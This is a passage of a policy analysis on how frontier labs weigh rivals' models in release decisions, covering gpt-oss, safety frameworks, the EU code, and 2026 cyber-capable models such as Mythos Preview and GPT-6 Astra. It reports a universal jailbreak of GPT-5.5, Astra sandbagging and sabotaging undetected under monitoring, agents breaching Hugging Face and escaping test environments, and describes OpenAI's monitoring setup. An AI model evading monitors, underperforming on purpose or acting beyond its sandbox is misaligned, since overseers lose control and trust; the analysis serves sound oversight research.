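Whether B has an excuse for releasing after A depends on why B releases. Parfit described a variant in which one person poisons the victim, and a second person, knowing that the victim is about to die painfully, saves another life by an act that kills the victim painlessly. Parfit held that only the poisoner harms the victim, because the second person would not have killed the victim without the poison. Similarly, if B releases only because A already has, A could have prevented all the added risk by holding back, and B is responsible for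 at most its own 0.3 points. But if B had been planning its launch for months and would have released anyway, A's restraint would not have kept the ability from the public. B then shares responsibility for the first 2 points, even though it released second.

Once A's model is permanently public, B can prevent only 0.3 points of risk by withholding its own. B had more influence earlier, when A was still forming expectations about what B would do. Suppose each lab thinks a release is worth up to 1 extra point of risk. A will release if it expects B to release, since its own model would then add only 0.3 points, but it will hold back if it expects B to hold back, since releasing would then add 2. B reasons the same way, so the stable outcomes are that both release or neither does, and both labs are better off by their own standards if neither does. A credible promise to hold back unless the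 other lab releases first could therefore prevent the full 2.3 points.

### The gpt-oss release

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and compared them with other available models. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so its behaviour as released shows little about what an attacker could turn it into. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested those.

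Even these copies performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) treats two questions separately. One is whether attackers could bring the larger model up to the High threshold, which does not depend on rivals' models. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that they could not. The other is whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, a question of marginal risk. On most of the tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

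Because both answers favoured release, we can't tell from this case how OpenAI would have decided if they had conflicted. It might have withheld a model that was below the threshold but far ahead of every other open model, or released one above the threshold because rivals had already published something similar. The comparison with o3 is relevant only to the threshold question. A closed model like o3 keeps its safeguards, so the marginal risk of releasing open weights depends mainly on what other open models can do.

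OpenAI was not a trailing lab when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, the company was already saying that its newer closed systems, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, might have dangerous biological capabilities. The decision to release gpt-oss was easier because of how it compared with other open models. A leading lab can put itself in a follower's position for a particular release by choosing a weaker model.

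### Policies that depend on rivals' safeguards

Three leading labs have written rivals' conduct into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a section called "Marginal risk", about the possibility that another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Critical is the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds. The company reasoned that such a model could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires, on three conditions:

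- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision soon after OpenAI published it. Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside the provision, because the company leaders on its Safety Advisory Group consider other developers' deployments whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient.

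OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would extend the framework to cover training as well as deployment. It still judged a new model against the existing thresholds in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. On 28 September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

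Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), which Google DeepMind works under, makes comparison with rivals an ordinary part of assessing a release. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. Google may also accept weaker protection for its model weights if that protection matches what other developers give to similar models. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not require itself to be more protective than the rival or to say publicly that it has made an adjustment.

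Google includes the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among its factors for misuse, but not among its factors for misalignment, where a model itself acts against its developers' intentions. The difference makes sense because people who want to misuse a model can partly substitute a similar one, so a second model adds less than its full misuse risk, whereas a second model that might escape control adds all of its risk to that of the first.

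The second version of Anthropic's policy was more permissive than the first. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The company reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and to press the US government to regulate. The policy that replaced the second version in February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for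 the whole industry.

Anthropic's older rule was the most vulnerable of these to the same-week problem. If two labs were about to cross the same threshold, each could have cited the other's progress as grounds for lowering safeguards before either had released anything. OpenAI's rule is safer in this respect because the company has to confirm that the rival has already acted. But the rival might keep its model in-house, where outside attackers can't use it. To justify lowering safeguards against misuse, OpenAI would need to show that people could get the rival's model.

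Rules like these can also encourage restraint. If every lab promises to keep strong safeguards unless a rival abandons them, and every lab believes the others, none has a reason to abandon its safeguards first. But a single developer that never made the promise can lead all the others to drop their safeguards by not having strong ones itself. In 2025, AI Lab Watch found that Elon Musk's company xAI had not made its safeguards depend on other labs', and doubted that they were as strong as xAI said.

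### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The European Union treats comparisons between models differently. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting a model on the market, a developer that signs the code must assess the model's risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again.

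A developer can avoid some of the work by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable existing one. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer then doesn't need independent outside evaluators if the existing model has already been shown to comply with the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers don't have to publish safety report summaries for models that qualify.

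The EU code differs from a marginal risk argument because it requires the existing model to be safe. Under OpenAI's rule, a rival's dangerous model with poor safeguards can be a reason for OpenAI to relax its own requirements. That model could not serve as a reference under the EU code because it has not been shown to comply.

Developers can rarely use a competitor's model for this purpose, because they have to compare benchmark scores and characteristics such as architecture, and usually only the company that built a model has that information. The exemption therefore mostly saves a company from repeating work on its own smaller models. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker used Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as an example. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the most capable of the three, is safe, and gives the other two similar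 protections, it has little left to do for them.

A lab's distance from the frontier affects its obligations in Europe. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI wrote that systemic risk under the AI Act centres on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered, and asked the Commission to focus enforcement on risks specific to the frontier. As the frontier moves, a developer could therefore release a model with last year's most dangerous ability and face less scrutiny than the first lab to do so. That makes sense if the ability is already widespread and society has adapted to it, but not if defenders still need time.

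### Small additions that accumulate

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that total risk can keep climbing while every lab truthfully reports a small addition. In the invented example, if ten more labs followed A and B and each added 0.3 percentage points, the yearly risk would rise from 3.3% to 6.3%, even though no single release after the first would look important.

In Parfit's best-known case of this type, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by too little for any of them to notice. Together, the torturers cause agony, and Parfit thought that each of them still acts wrongly. By the same reasoning, a lab could not defend a release simply by showing that its effect was too small to measure.

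Whether risk accumulates in this way depends on how quickly the additions shrink. If every release after B's adds half as much as the one before, the yearly risk will never exceed 3.6%, however many labs release models. Additions should shrink fast when the models are close substitutes with similar safeguards. They may not shrink when each new model is a little more capable, cheaper or easier to misuse than the last, and AI models usually do get cheaper and more capable. OpenAI found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models. An addition of this kind is small by itself, but it becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

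One reply is to measure danger against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google measures its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. A lab using such a baseline cannot argue that its model is harmless just because other recent models offer the same help. But the fixed baseline applies only when a lab decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. When the lab then decides how strong those safeguards should be, both frameworks let it consider what rivals have done, so the baseline can move again. OpenAI requires that a change not meaningfully increase overall risk, but this does not keep the baseline fixed if the company judges each change separately.

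Supporters of judging releases by marginal risk can answer that a lab controls only its own releases. The AI Lab Watch post argues that, to prevent misuse through its own service, a developer only needs to avoid giving attackers more help than they already get from open-weight models, stolen models and models with weak safeguards. Google similarly thinks that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. If B spent heavily to prevent the last 0.3 points, the money might do more good if spent on defences against both models. This is a reasonable argument about how B should use its resources, but it does not show that the total risk is acceptable. Somebody still has to add up the risk from every lab, and a lab's report on its marginal risk may not include that total.

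Williams and Freund, AI policy researchers at GovAI, argue that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause but used its exception whenever rivals were less careful, it would have had an incentive to claim that its own addition to the risk was small "even when it wasn't". Any lab with a similar rule has the same incentive, because the company that wants to release the model also estimates the risk. It gains from assuming that rivals will release soon, that their safeguards are weak, and that attackers can easily switch between models.

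OpenAI's conditions partly address this problem, because outsiders can challenge a change that the company has announced and explained. But the comparison is hard for outsiders to check when labs publish little about their safeguards. In 2025, AI Lab Watch found almost no information about how Google DeepMind's safeguards worked.

The same post suggests another approach for the security of model weights, where the strongest protection may be too expensive for one company to adopt alone. A lab could keep its security substantially better than its rivals', prepare to prove it, say openly that racing has left the industry's security in a bad state, and try to coordinate improvements. It could then admit that it was accepting too much risk because of competition, without having to claim that its own share of the risk was small.

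## Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Astra: release decisions in 2026

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide who could use models that find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Anthropic withheld such a model from the public in April, and OpenAI released one with similar test scores the same month. In August OpenAI slowed its work on a stronger model. The decisions came close enough together to ask how much each one depended on which lab was ahead.

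### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Signs during training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours checking that it would not damage internal systems, a step it had never taken before. In later tests, the model autonomously found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers.

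On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview generally. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's safety framework did not require this decision. In a footnote to its *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, the company had assessed four dangers: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned behaviour, and the automation of AI research. Hacking was not among them. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new weapons would stay low even after a general release. The policy also contains a promise that applies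 only while Anthropic leads, but the company did not rely on it for this decision.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the abilities that made the model useful to defenders would also speed up attacks if everyone had them. This reason holds only while attackers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere.

The best outside evidence on whether rivals had such a model comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model,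 Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It did establish that Mythos Preview was ahead of every other model it had tested. Anthropic's release decision is therefore a fairly good example of premise 1, which concerns decisions that arise only for the first lab to reach an ability.

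### GPT-5.5 and the first public release

Before the end of April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in ChatGPT and through its API, which lets other companies build on its models. AISI tested this model too, using capture-the-flag tasks in which a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. At the highest of four difficulty levels, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4%.

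GPT-5.5 also became the second model to finish the 32-step simulation. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in May, did considerably better. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

| AISI test | Mythos Preview, first version | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
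|---|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% | no comparable figure |
| 32-step company network | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | not completed | not completed | 3 of 10 attempts |

These differences are too small to rank the first two models. AISI had originally reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, so its score changed between reports by more than the gap between the two labs' models. With ten attempts at a simulation, one more success could easily be luck. The newer Mythos version does seem to have been stronger. The main evidence is that it completed a test no model had completed before.

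Anthropic therefore reached the ability first, but OpenAI was the first to offer the public something close to it. OpenAI had no record of public misuse to learn from, since only Anthropic's staff and selected partners had used Mythos Preview.

Attackers could not use Mythos Preview without stealing it or gaining access through a partner, so its existence did little to lower GPT-5.5's marginal risk. If the two models were roughly equally capable, GPT-5.5 added nearly all the risk of a first release, apart from what its safeguards prevented.

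Those safeguards had at least one serious weakness. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its protections several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked. AISI's experts had time and help from OpenAI that a typical attacker would lack, so the result shows that determined people could probably get past the safeguards, but not how many did.

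The Decoder suggested that the results might mean Anthropic could have skipped its restriction, or that critics were right to suspect it was due to a shortage of computing power. The first suggestion relies on hindsight, because nobody outside OpenAI could test GPT-5.5 this way when Anthropic made its decision. It also fits the early version of Mythos Preview better than the newer one. The second is harder to dismiss. When Anthropic later released a model of the same class, it charged less than half as much and still limited how long subscribers could use it without paying extra, because it was unsure it could meet demand. A shortage of chips would have given Anthropic some reason to restrict an expensive model even without security concerns. Anthropic may have had both motives, though its published reasons mention only security.

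Neither company seems to have needed a special effort to produce this ability. AISI attributed the gains to general improvements in reasoning, coding and working independently. If that is right, a lab cannot avoid the decision by not training its models for hacking, and any competitor that catches up in general ability will soon face a similar one.

### What the head start was worth

Defenders in Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview for at most 23 days before GPT-5.5 became public. If GPT-5.5 does not count as a comparable model, they had nine weeks, until Anthropic made a general release on 9 June. Both periods were short compared with the time it takes to repair software. Researchers who find a flaw usually wait up to 90 days before publishing it, so that the software's makers can write a fix and users can install it. Even for a flaw reported on the first day of the programme, the 90 days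 would have ended on 6 July.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

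Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, benefited more slowly. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 by 22 May. Anthropic expected many more fixes, since most flaws were still within the 90 days, and thought its count left out some fixes that maintainers hadn't announced. But it also described a shortage of people to confirm each flaw, write a report and design a repair, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

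The situation had improved little by late summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the security firm VulnCheck, reviewed Anthropic's public records nearly five months after the launch. Garrity counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic's ledger listed 202 (0.8%) as fixed. Anthropic had told maintainers about fewer than a tenth of the findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

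The figure of 202 understates what the programme achieved. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that, so the ledger leaves out much of the work that partners did on their own software. Anthropic's separate dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity criticised the discrepancy. VulnCheck sells vulnerability information and so has an interest in the subject, but the counts come from Anthropic's own data.

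The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier doubted that the head start relied on a unique ability. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complained that Anthropic had not released enough detail for anyone to check. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, but it maintains that they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at turning flaws into working attacks. AISI's simulations support the second point, since they test whether a model can carry out an attack, not just spot a bug.

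Models that anyone could buy also helped defenders. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities through a new Anthropic security product. They were fixing their own code, so they did not have to wait for volunteers to patch it.

The head start was probably valuable to the large companies that took part, and much less so to everyone who depends on thinly staffed open-source projects. Holding the model back for longer would have helped those projects only if they had had more people to write fixes and OpenAI had also held back GPT-5.5. This case therefore gives Premise 2 limited support. Anthropic's decision changed what some defenders could do for a few weeks, but OpenAI's next release and the shortage of people to write fixes limited its effect.

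### OpenAI slows down over Astra

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's own framework. It announced this the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them, all without human help. A model is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from start to finish.

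OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company voluntarily told the administration about the delay. The article adds that this may be the first time a frontier lab has promised to slow down one of its own models because of concerns about hacking.

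OpenAI had already disclosed in July that its AI agents had breached Hugging Face's systems during testing. Astra was not involved, but the breach led OpenAI to rebuild much of the security around its research.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other Astra projects had not yet restarted, though smaller training runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the halt as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

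The new monitoring requires continuing computation and staff time. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators, which review the model's actions and reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

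OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20 units of compute for every 100 used to run the monitored models (inference). The estimate is not a share of all OpenAI's computing, and the amount varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the expense reduces what the company can spend on research or keep as profit.

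### The launch, and what the system card added

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. It planned to release the model widely soon but to restrict its most advanced hacking abilities, first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Two days later it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning. A limited set of organisations got it at once, and paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

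OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence behind the Critical rating. In one test, the company's security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version that lacked some of the normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a similar test, it gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

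Irregular, an outside security firm, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used this result to argue that Astra fell short of a threshold that refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Instead, it relied on its own experts' tests and chose the stricter classification, which brought extra costs and delay.

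The system card also shows that OpenAI's standard safeguards block most use of Astra's most dangerous ability, writing code that proves a flaw can be exploited. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Four outside teams looked for jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass, and none found one before launch.

OpenAI reported that Astra respected security restrictions more reliably in tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra was also harder to monitor. To catch bad behaviour, OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. The company still released it, with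 similar monitoring for most outside users who let the model operate tools.

### What the breach explains, and what being ahead explains

OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of why it slowed down. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after the breach to secure its systems. The table groups the measures by the events OpenAI linked to them.

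| Measure | What it covered | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to model runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Frontier models in research | July breach |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Newest models intended for release | July breach |
| Longer hold on the largest run | Future versions of Astra | Breach and signs of Astra's abilities |
| Strictest isolation, and monitoring of all tool use | Astra | Finding of 7 August |
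| Limited access to advanced hacking | Astra | Critical level |

None of these measures depends directly on how OpenAI ranks against other labs. A lab three months behind would also have had to secure its systems after such a breach, and the Critical threshold applies regardless of what models rivals have. OpenAI also applied part of the new monitoring to every model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

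OpenAI may not have been ahead in hacking. In June Anthropic had described its restricted model Mythos 5 as the strongest in the world in cybersecurity. Yet Anthropic did not pause in August. It said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If being in the lead had forced OpenAI to pause, Anthropic should have felt at least as much pressure.

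The breach does not fully explain Astra's delay either. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes from test environments, and that AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions during hacking tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, most of them by Mythos 5. The companies evidently judged similar problems differently. OpenAI had also suffered a public breach at another company, and its framework called for a pause at the level Astra seemed to have reached.

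OpenAI's position near the frontier mattered more to what it expected to happen next. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for the same development outside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A lab near the frontier can give others this kind of early warning. OpenAI also needed harder hacking tests. It had retired its older ones because models scored too well on them, and it added two new ones of its own for Astra.

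Competition may also have affected how long the slowdown lasted. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out, and a longer delay would have given them more time to compete without Astra on the market. But OpenAI said it released Astra because its safeguards had become sufficient, and nothing it has published shows that it would have waited longer without rivals.

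### Fable 5: what had changed since April

By then Anthropic had reversed part of its April decision. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic restricted it to Glasswing partners at first.

The main change since April was in the safeguards. As Anthropic explained at the launch, separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request seems to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious, so they also catch harmless requests, but it expected them to intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

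This let Anthropic sell a very capable model for ordinary work while withholding the ability that had worried it, an option it did not have in April. OpenAI later did much the same with Astra. Withholding one ability makes the release dilemma less severe, because defenders and customers lose less than they would if the lab withheld the whole model. Any lab with good safeguards could do this, whether or not it leads the frontier.

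Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the safeguards improved and how much Anthropic became more willing to rely on them. On 22 May, 18 days before the launch, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for such models. It later said that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before release. Outside testing supports some of its confidence. Participants in a public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of work, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. AISI had earlier broken GPT-5.5's safeguards completely in six hours.

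By then, GPT-5.5 had been public for more than a month, and Anthropic expected many companies to have models like Mythos Preview soon. Defenders had had nine weeks with the model, and Anthropic had announced on 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that about 150 more organisations would join them. Anthropic credited the safeguards for its decision to release, but it would have lost more customers to OpenAI with each month it waited.

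Anthropic began publicly comparing Fable 5 with rivals' models three days after the launch. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, after Amazon researchers got the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that its precautions made the model's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. It then tested that argument on the Amazon report, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model that Anthropic tried could do the same.

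Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model was available again the next day. The comparison with other models is a good argument that this bypass added little risk. That argument does not apply to a universal jailbreak, which could have exposed abilities that, according to Anthropic, no other model had.

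## How close together labs reach the same capability thresholds

GPT-5.5 became publicly available 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If gaps between labs are usually that short, the first lab to reach a capability has little time before other labs' decisions also matter, which makes premises 1 and 2 much weaker. If that gap was unusually short, being first matters more. The evidence comes from the dates when labs declared that a model had crossed a threshold, test scores, and a few discoveries that two labs made at almost the same time.

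### Biology: four declarations in 90 days

In the spring of 2025, AI companies still said that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. By late August, four of them had announced that their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* lists the models.

| Lab | Model | Released | Declared | Days after Anthropic | Stated scope |
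|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 56 | Biological and chemical, in practice biological |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 71 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 90 | Biological and chemical |

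The last two declaration dates come from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025). xAI had been selling Grok 4 for six weeks when it published the card. If we use release dates instead, Grok 4 comes before OpenAI's model, and the interval between the first and last of the four models shrinks from 90 days to 71.

None of these dates shows when a model first had the ability. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but it had not established that the model had done so. The other labs' announcements were similarly cautious. The previous generation of models may also have reached the threshold. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had cleared o3-pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but the AI Lab Watch post argues that their published tests did not support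 this.

Anthropic more likely declared first because it read uncertain results more cautiously, or had a policy that made it act on them sooner, than because it had the most capable model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, Claude Opus 4 scores 143. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro both score 147. The margins of error overlap, and a general index is a weak measure of biology capability in particular, but these scores provide no evidence that Anthropic was ahead.

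This counts against premise 1, because the lab that first decided how to protect a model that might be dangerous in biology seems to have relied on judgement, and a lab in second or third place could have done the same.

### Hacking: similar models, different labels

Labs have no common threshold for hacking, so the dates are harder to compare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading labs, reported an emerging consensus among its members in February 2026. But its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also calls clear thresholds "inherently difficult" to set, because people keep discovering new vulnerabilities and patching old ones. As a result, an ability that looks extreme one year may be ordinary the next.

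| Lab | Model | Date | What the lab did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Treated a model as High for the first time |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Restricted release, outside its formal thresholds |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 1 September 2026 | Rated a model Critical for the first time |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Gave selected partners access two weeks before the public |

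Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. AISI later treated the two models as the joint frontier in hacking at that date. OpenAI classed its model as High for hacking, but Anthropic made no equivalent declaration because its framework had no hacking threshold. Judging by declarations alone would therefore suggest that OpenAI led, even though the two labs reached this level of ability together.

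The same problem arises with OpenAI's Critical level. No rival uses that label, so any equivalent has to be inferred from test results. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 171 in October on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, though they warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The tie suggests that Anthropic had a model of similar strength within weeks of Astra's launch, but it doesn't establish that Opus 5.5 meets OpenAI's definition of Critical.

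Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cyber defenders, with its usual guardrails removed (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). It also announced that the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. So within six months of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, OpenAI and Google had also started to give defenders abilities that they withheld from ordinary customers.

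Differences in scope make the labs even harder to compare. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a separate danger, while the four dangers that Anthropic assessed for Mythos Preview under its policy did not include it. The thresholds also change over time. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, so Deep Think and Argon fell under different versions.

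### From points to months

Scores avoid some of these problems because one tester applies the same measure to every lab. But converting a difference in points into a length of time requires a rule, and the choice of rule can change the estimated lead by months.

Epoch AI worked through the conversion for open-weight models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked back for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was no better. The lag on that day is the time since that date:

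lag = today − last date on which the frontier was at or below the open model's score.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI score of 151.6. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the frontier stayed at about 150 until 18 November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind on the day of its release. By 28 May it was more than six months behind, although neither model had changed.

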